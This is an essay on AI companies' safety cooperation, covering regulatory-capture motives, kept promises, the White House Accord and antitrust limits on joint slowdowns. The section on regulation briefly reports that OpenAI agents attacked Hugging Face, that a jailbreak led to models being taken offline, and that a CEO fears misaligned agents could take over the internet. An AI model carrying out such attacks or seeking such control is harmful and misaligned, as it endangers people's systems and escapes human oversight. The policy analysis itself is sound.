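Some safety tasks are closer to the standards game. Suppose a contribution still costs 6 but is useless unless both developers make it, in which case each receives a benefit worth 8. Each gains 2 if both contribute, and a developer that stops while the other continues gives up that gain, so neither wants to break the agreement. However, both could remain stuck at zero if neither starts.

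Shared testing software works partly this way. Each new user of Inspect, the British institute's testing package, gives others more reason to write tests for it.

Labels that record where a picture came from, and whether AI made it, also become more useful as more companies support them. An image generator can attach such a label, but viewers benefit only if the software or website they use can read it. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity in February 2021 to create a common standard. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024.

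That took at least three years, longer than the FMF needed for its agreement on warnings. Image generators did not become popular until 2022, so the AI companies had little reason to hurry before then. Companies also have some reason to hold back on labels, because a person who wants to pass off an AI image as a photograph will prefer a generator that doesn't add them. People can also remove many labels by taking a screenshot. Matching incentives can keep companies in an agreement, but they don't guarantee that it will come quickly or work well.

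Sharing incident reports in a common format involves both coordination and free-riding. Companies benefit from using the same format because they can compare one another's reports, just as they benefit from a common safety benchmark. But filling in the reports takes work and may reveal embarrassing mistakes, so each company still has a reason to leave that to others. The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing system used standard formats for cyber threats, yet contributions still fell sharply. An AI incident exchange could show other members' reports only to companies that submit their own, but a company might then submit its least useful ones.

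## Is the cooperation meant to influence regulation?

Some of the cooperation is probably meant to influence regulation. Political motives explain the companies' public promises better than their private exchanges of tests and warnings, which earn little credit from the government because it never sees them. But Anthropic's chief executive has repeatedly asked for binding law, which a company that simply wanted to avoid such law would be unlikely to do. His motive is easier to judge from the kind of law he wants, and Anthropic's public and private proposals have differed on that.

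### Three possible motives

Rivals might cooperate on safety to reduce a danger they share. They might hope to prevent a law by doing enough on their own that the public stops demanding one. Or they might want a law, as long as it costs their rivals more than it costs them.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how firms can forestall a law by acting voluntarily. Citizens who want a law must pay to organise and lobby for it, so firms that act first can make a campaign not worth its cost. Suppose a law would require 10 units of safety work, each worth $1 million to the public and costing the industry $1 million, and a campaign for the law would cost the public $4 million. If the industry does nothing, the public campaigns and comes out $6 million ahead. If the industry volunteers six units, a campaign would win only four more, worth the same $4 million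 that the campaign costs, so the public has nothing to gain from it. The public is still $6 million ahead, and the industry saves $4 million.

If campaigning becomes cheaper, the industry has to volunteer more. Maxwell and colleagues found signs of this in the United States, where toxic chemical emissions fell faster in states with more members of conservation groups. But the bargain fails if the public can't check what the industry delivers. An industry that promises six units and delivers two leaves the public $4 million worse off than the law would have.

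*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a firm might welcome an expense that its rivals must also bear. Suppose a testing rule costs every developer $30 million a year. A leader with 1,000 business contracts pays $30,000 per contract, and a challenger with 100 pays $300,000. If the challenger has to raise its prices, and the leader can then charge $50,000 more per contract without losing customers, the leader takes in an extra $50 million, which is $20 million more than the rule costs it. If the rule exempts the challenger, the leader loses $30 million.

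| Motive | Voluntary effort | Attitude to binding law |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce shared risk | Continues when no law is likely | Favours one that covers every dangerous developer |
| Forestall law | Rises and falls with the threat of law | Opposes it, or accepts a weak version |
| Raise rivals' costs | Matters little | Favours one whose costs fall mainly on challengers |

Signalling theory, which Michael Spence developed in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees, helps distinguish informative promises from empty ones. Outsiders learn something from a promise only if a careless company would find it too expensive to copy. If a reputation for safety is worth $10 million and signing a declaration costs any company $1 million, careful and careless companies will both sign. Admitting inspectors who publish what they find might cost a careful company $4 million and a careless one $15 million,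 in which case only the careful company would do it. But if companies could keep the inspectors away from embarrassing material, the careless company's cost might fall to $7 million, and it would admit them too.

### The chemical industry's experience

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The industry's American trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme that required members to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and relations with their neighbours. The association did not penalise members that ignored the codes.

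King and Lenox (2000) studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tracking toxic emissions from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Firms that polluted more for their size and type of business were more likely to join, and after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

Later work suggested a worse result on pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 2,963 plants up to 2001 and accounted for dirtier firms' tendency to join. They estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study, they found that the programme cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%.

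The difference makes sense if firms were protecting a shared reputation. An explosion makes the news and harms the whole industry, while few people notice a gradual change in emissions. AI developers may likewise cooperate best on preventing failures the public would see. Sanctions also seem to matter. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programmes and found that the forestry programme, which expelled firms that didn't comply, avoided attracting the worst polluters.

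### Promises and political dates

Several of the companies' joint announcements came within a week of political events. Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023, and four of them announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) five days later. The AI Safety Fund followed that October, five days before President Biden signed an executive order on AI and a week before the first international AI safety summit. Amazon and Meta joined the FMF the day before the next summit.

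The dates are weaker evidence than they look. One of the July commitments was to set up or join a forum for sharing safety standards, so the FMF's founders were doing what they had just promised. AI policy also has a crowded calendar. If 12 important events a year fell at random, the chance that a given announcement came within five days of one would be

1 − (354/365)¹² = 31%

A better test is what companies do when regulation becomes less likely. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and two months later the FMF's members signed their agreement to exchange warnings. This suggests that they cooperate because they share risks rather than to forestall regulation, though they had begun negotiating while the order was in force. A change to Anthropic's own policy suggests the opposite. In February 2026, with no federal safety law in prospect, the company dropped its unilateral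 commitment to slow or stop when it couldn't show that risks were under control. The campaigner Nathan Calvin includes that change in a list of complaints, which the blogger Zvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

The threat returned in June 2026. The White House used export controls to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline over an alleged jailbreak that Amazon had told it about, according to Zvi's *AI #173*. A month later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. From then on, the two motives are hard to separate, because an incident that makes AI look more dangerous also increases demand for a law.

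The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 came out of that period. It calls for internal controls, a monitoring team, an external auditor and, according to the Associated Press, a board committee. It also calls for regular meetings with officials, at least one of which has taken place. The accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty, so it resembles Responsible Care more than a law.

But the companies hardly needed the Accord to deter President Trump from regulating them. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's September essay, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. If the companies were trying to prevent regulation, they were more likely thinking of state legislatures and the next Congress, which Democrats will control from January 2027.

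### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents could do. He feared that a more capable group might take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. He proposed that:

- each frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees;
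- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would need government support;
- democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step of its CEO's three-step plan, admitting evaluators, and asked governments to require this of other developers. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit such evaluators too. Elon Musk's endorsement committed him to less, since he expected research to continue at the same speed while companies withheld some capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports.

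Amodei described voluntary standards as a stopgap. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that laws take time, so companies should set standards "in parallel with the regulatory route". Voluntary standards can still forestall a law, even if that isn't the intent. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, this happens because the public already has most of what it wanted and stops campaigning.

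Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlined a federal law for developers at or near the frontier. Companies would have to assess risks before training, internally using or releasing a new frontier model, and publicly disclose serious incidents. The government or licensed testers would examine the models, and officials could block the training or use of a dangerous one. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the regulator could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

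OpenAI published its own memo, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. In it, Altman and company president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards required at each new level of capability. They wanted shared standards so that cautious companies wouldn't fall behind, and cited OpenAI's pause in training that September, which they said came at a "real competitive cost".

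The memo names no law, regulator or penalty, although it is often mentioned alongside Amodei's essay as a call for binding limits. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's limits would rest on agreement between developers, and Anthropic's on law. A voluntary agreement better fits an attempt to forestall regulation, though one memo isn't enough to establish what OpenAI wants from Congress.

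OpenAI proposes using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word, as the yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains models make by reasoning step by step. A limit based mainly on perplexity would therefore restrict a company that improves its models through bigger training runs sooner than one that improves them through better reasoning. OpenAI suggests combining perplexity with other tests, which would reduce the problem.

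### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the rules written for its own benefit. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The economist George Stigler had argued in 1971 that industries usually seek regulation because it protects them from competition.

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by frightening people. Aidan Gomez of Cohere made a similar charge when he called the leading American companies a cartel. These companies could benefit from regulation even if they aren't lying about the danger, because a large firm can spread the cost of lawyers, auditors and tests over more customers and has more influence over what the standards say, as The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) points out. Ramaswamy,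 McCune and Perault warned in a December 2025 policy paper, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, that without start-ups, large incumbents would control the market. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, which has its own stake in the rules because it invests in start-ups. China's Global Times has also accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of seeking a "regulatory monopoly" over Chinese developers.

Anthropic replied to Sacks in October 2025 that start-ups were among its most important customers and that it had no reason to harm them. It said it had supported exempting smaller companies from parts of SB 53, California's AI transparency law. Amodei also claims that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, for example by delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

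The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture for another reason. According to UA.News, he argues that capture usually takes years and happens out of sight, while AI regulation is the subject of a loud public debate in which most people distrust the industry.

Anthropic argues convincingly that a law limited to developers at or near the frontier would spare most start-ups. But such a law would cover the companies trying to catch up with Anthropic, which are the rivals it has most reason to burden. Whether they would bear a heavier burden than Anthropic depends on what the law requires. Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If a law required every frontier developer to spend $200 million a year on an evaluator, that would be 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year and 20%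 for one earning $1 billion.

The waiting period, by contrast, would often slow the leader while others caught up, because it applies to models that are much more capable than earlier ones. A company that only wanted to raise its rivals' costs would ask for expensive audits but not a waiting period.

### Can asking for a law be a way to avoid one?

Requests from companies for mandatory rules are evidence against the simplest form of forestalling, in which companies offer promises so that no law passes. But companies could still be supporting a mild law to stop a strict one. One stricter proposal is a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A federal law can also override state laws, which is called preemption.

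The best evidence for this version is a 37-page draft bill, made public in October 2026, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to the company, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only by showing an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, possibly including parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed.

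Within days Anthropic promised to revise the language on preemption. Amodei went further in his November essay, writing that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with both points and quoted Amodei's reason for wanting a law: "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

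Tech Trenches considers the leaked draft the more honest statement of what Anthropic wants. It may be, but companies write draft bills to win votes, and preemption was popular with the Republicans who controlled Congress. The draft therefore shows what Anthropic was willing to accept, not necessarily what it preferred. The essay doesn't prove Anthropic's preference either, because floor and liability provisions have become easier to ask for with Democrats about to take over. The text that Anthropic's lobbyists support in 2027 will be better evidence, especially if it again limits what states may do.

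Lobbying records can't settle whether the cooperation is meant to influence regulation. US companies must disclose how much they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they discuss, but not which side they take. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000, but either company could have spent that money lobbying for strict rules or against them.

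OpenAI and Anthropic have taken different public positions on regulation. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers guard against catastrophic harm. Anthropic first asked for changes and then concluded that the bill would probably do more good than harm. Before the 2026 elections OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours safeguards. Rivals on opposite sides of these campaigns are unlikely to be using their safety cooperation to carry out a joint lobbying plan. They may still share narrower aims, such as keeping control of the technical standards that any law would use.

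### Which promises have they kept?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about the commitments, which began in July 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was only 17%. A company can protect its weights without publishing how, so the low score may partly reflect secrecy.

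| Promise | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Set up or join a safety forum | July 2023 | Six of the seven original signatories belong to the FMF |
| Publish a safety framework | May 2024 | 12 of 20 signatories had done so by March 2025 |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | September 2026 | Work has begun |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | September 2026 | Four outside assessors agreed in November |
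| Auditor and internal team under the Accord | September 2026 | Due by the end of December |
| Delay to Anthropic's next training run | Announced November 2026 | Planned to last until January |

The delay is hard to check because outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see the training start. The strongest evidence for it is that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could lead to lawsuits. The company has also begun a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Anthropic decides what counts as such research, and no outsider appears to be checking.

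A company may keep a promise for reasons that have little to do with regulators. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then become more interested in it. Existing staff also apply pressure. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter about pacing AI development in July 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Recruits and staff know the work well, so an empty promise would impress them less than it would a politician.

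The promise to embed evaluators is the most informative on the list, provided the evaluators see enough. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei offered them desks, badges, company computers and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable. METR had started working inside the company on 12 August, a month before the essay, and stayed until 29 October. It reported that AI capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

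Zvi concludes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. That reason is understandable, but a careless company could also give it, so each restriction makes the promise less informative.

Critics also question whether the evaluators are independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. Accenture has no such family connection, but it could lose a $1 billion contract. A law could reduce both problems by having the regulator choose the evaluators and charge the AI companies for the evaluations.

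## Does competition law prevent safety cooperation?

Competition law does not prevent most safety cooperation. AI developers may exchange warnings, test each other's models and fund research together, provided this cooperation doesn't involve prices or launch plans. But a court could treat an agreement to slow down as a cartel even if it made everyone safer, and four companies already face a lawsuit that accuses them of making such an agreement.

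### The American rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Read literally, the ban covers almost every contract, so in 1911 the Supreme Court limited it to unreasonable restraints. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals automatically, or per se, including deals to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. They judge most others under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, for example by making products worse. The defendants can then show that it also benefits competition, for example by creating a product that neither could have made alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

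Safety counts in this test only if it helps competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence without deciding whether the danger was real. The Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, so a defendant can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition is harmful.

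Both the government and private plaintiffs can sue, and private plaintiffs recover three times their losses if they win. Suppose a court found that an illegal slowdown had cost each of five million subscribers $12. The total loss would be $60 million and the damages $180 million, and the plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies.

Congress reduced this risk for joint research in the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. The act requires courts to judge research ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, or $60 million in the example. Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, but generally not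 promises to restrict a member's other research. It could therefore cover a shared safety laboratory, but not a promise to train smaller models.

According to Mondaq, the two agencies' 2014 guidance on cyber threats covers technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to block it, but not prices, costs, output or strategic plans. A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The Electric Power Research Institute received one in 2000 for an exchange of cyber warnings among energy companies. These letters don't bind courts or private plaintiffs, although a judge may find them persuasive.

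### The European rules

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Because the ban covers concerted practices, officials can act against an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior Commission official made this point about pricing software. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many research agreements between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%, if all of them get full access to the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would probably exceed that share. They could still cooperate, but they would have to be ready to show that the agreement benefits consumers and restricts competition no more than necessary.

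### Four acts, from safest to riskiest

Sharing a jailbreak is close to what the 2014 statement describes. If Anthropic tells Google how an attacker got past Claude's safeguards, Google learns nothing about Anthropic's prices or plans. A warning about an unreleased model's abilities is riskier because rivals may infer launch plans from it. The sender can, however, leave out the model's name and launch date.

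Testing a rival's model is also fairly safe legally. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which were already on sale, and each company remained free to sell and improve its own. A new exchange could probably qualify for the 1984 act's protection. The risk would rise if the companies tested unreleased models and passed the results to their sales staff, or if neither could launch without the other's approval.

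A minimum safety test needs more care, because it can keep competitors out. In 1980 makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the US National Fire Protection Association with people who voted against approving plastic pipe. They said plastic was a fire hazard. A plastic-pipe maker sued and won $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law tripled, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) could face the same accusation if its founders wrote a test that open models couldn't pass for reasons unrelated to danger. The 2004 extension would protect SAFA from triple damages if it ran an open and balanced process, but it wouldn't protect the companies that took part.

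A standards body can also become a channel for collusion. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City hotels had fixed room rates through shared software, partly because each hotel allegedly knew that its competitors were giving the software private data. Another appeals court, which covers California, had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels a year earlier, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). If SAFA collected launch dates to schedule its tests, it would be wise not to show them to other members.

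An agreement to slow training or delay releases carries the most legal risk of the four. It limits what customers can buy, so a court might condemn it per se. Even under the rule of reason, the companies would have to name a benefit to competition. They could argue that customers buy more from an industry they trust. That argument might work for a delay to fix data leaks, but it's harder to make for a delay to prevent a pandemic, which would mostly harm people who had never bought the product.

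Two kinds of slowdown remain legal. A company may slow down by itself, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next training run. Rivals may also jointly ask Congress to slow them all down, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961.

### The dispute over a waiver

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for an exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

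Past and present antitrust officials were sceptical of an exemption for safety cooperation. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, wrote that existing laws deal with dangerous products and that AI is not exempt from them. Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competitors. Jonathan Kanter, Biden's antitrust chief at the Justice Department, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse.

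Stanley Woodward, who now oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, was more open. He said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 statement to cover AI. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he added that any frontier developer that wanted a meeting would get one, but that none had asked.

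Much of this disagreement comes from people discussing different acts. Kanter is right about warnings and tests, but Amodei also wanted companies to agree on the pace of progress, and the law is a real obstacle to that. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than a waiver for conversations.

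Regulators can't grant such an exemption alone, because they can promise not to sue but only Congress can take away other people's right to sue. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But the bill was stuck in the Senate in November, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has said "there is no world" in which he would support an exemption for the companies.

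Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, preferred guidance to an exemption. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that the engineers' case might prevent even the agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. If so, new guidance could reassure companies about warnings and tests but could do little to reassure them about a slowdown.

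No antitrust guidance on AI safety appears to have come out by early December. The Justice Department issued guidance on 3 December, but it concerns how prosecutors should judge a company's own controls on AI, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). Meanwhile, the 2015 act that exempts exchanges of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law would lapse on 11 December unless Congress renewed it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House version of the defence bill would extend the act through 2035.

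### The class action

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development, mostly on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged the pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

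The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Their argument closely follows the engineers' case. They say competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted from the complaint in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

The plaintiffs first have to show that an agreement exists, and praise for an essay is weak evidence of one. Musk expected research to continue at the same speed. Altman came closest to accepting an offer when he promised to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators, but that promise concerned inspections, not the speed of research. The private talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could matter more. If the case survives the companies' first attempt to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs can demand records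 of what was said.

Plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. In a recent case against Google, consumers claimed that its deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed, according to The Legal 500. AI subscribers would likewise have to show what better model they would have had, and when. The court in their case doesn't appear to have ruled on any of this by early December.

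### What the White House Accord changes

The Accord creates no legal duties and no exemption from competition law, and government approval isn't a defence by itself. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies propping up petrol prices would have gained no immunity even if federal officials had known and tacitly approved. The Accord's signatories would therefore take a serious risk by using its regular meetings to coordinate their launches. Their actual promises to hire an auditor and set up a monitoring team are much safer, because neither limits what a company sells.

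### How to tell a research venture from a cartel

The economics of joint research makes the legal question harder. Firms that plan research jointly do more of it only when spillovers are high, but they earn more either way, so higher profits don't show whether their agreement increased research.

Carmakers have twice been accused of cooperating to hold back cleaner technology. In the 1950s, American manufacturers agreed to work together on controlling exhaust fumes and to share their patents, which seems a sensible way to prevent free-riding. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them, alleging that they had used the arrangement to delay cleaner cars. The manufacturers settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a combined €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler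 avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

| | Agreement that raises research | Agreement that slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Members promise | A minimum amount of safety work | A maximum amount of training, or a later release |
| A member cheats by | Doing less than it promised | Doing more than it promised |
| Spillovers beforehand | Large | Small |
| Members exchange | Test results and methods | Launch dates and training budgets |
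| Research outside the agreement | Remains free | Also faces limits |

The second row may be the most useful in court because it shows up in the rules members write to police each other. In the earlier two-firm example, when β is 0.8, the firms agree on 31.3 units of research each, and a firm that secretly broke the agreement would do only 18.8. When β is 0.2, they agree on 15.9, and a firm that cheated would do 28.3. Penalties for doing too little research therefore suggest the first kind of agreement, while penalties for doing too much suggest a cartel.

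A minimum safety test can be legitimate cooperation or a restraint on competition, depending on its terms. If every model must pass a two-week test, the members do more safety work and customers wait a little longer. If the members add a three-month waiting period that the testers don't need, the rule begins to look like an agreement on release dates.

Shared danger creates a more serious problem. An agreement to slow down and prevent a catastrophe would need penalties for companies that go too fast, so it would look like a cartel in the table. It could still be worth having. In Gan's illustrative race model, a common rule on speed makes catastrophe far less likely. An economist can weigh that lower risk against slower progress, but after the engineers' case a court probably can't. Congress can make that tradeoff, which is the best argument for a slowdown by law instead of by private agreement.

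### How much does legal risk explain?

Legal risk has had some effect on cooperation. In April 2026, doubts about antitrust law limited what companies told each other about copying. The companies had reason to be careful. Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wouldn't discuss that exchange specifically when Semafor asked about it, but he said his team monitored such matters in AI (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). The director of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has also asked Congress for clearer guidance.

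But the companies' conduct suggests that the law rarely stopped them from doing what they badly wanted to do. When Woodward spoke, five days after Amodei asked for a waiver, no one had accepted his offer of a meeting. By then, OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks without a waiver. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

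The forms of cooperation with the least antitrust risk are among the least developed. Giving money to outside researchers raises almost no antitrust problem, yet the AI Safety Fund remains small. Antitrust law doesn't stop the FMF from publishing how many warnings its members exchange, or a developer from publishing its own safety methods. Planning a standards body that might shut out competitors is legally riskier than any of these, yet three companies have spent months on it. Antitrust law also doesn't explain well why the second testing agreement failed, since the rules were the same in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with testing.

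The law is a much better explanation for the lack of a joint slowdown, though not the only one, because a company that expects to win the race has its own reason not to slow down. Requesting a business review letter from the Justice Department would help to distinguish legal from commercial reasons. The request costs little and could cover a detailed exchange of warnings about unreleased models. If the department approved the plan and the companies still shared no more than they do now, their reasons for holding back would be commercial.
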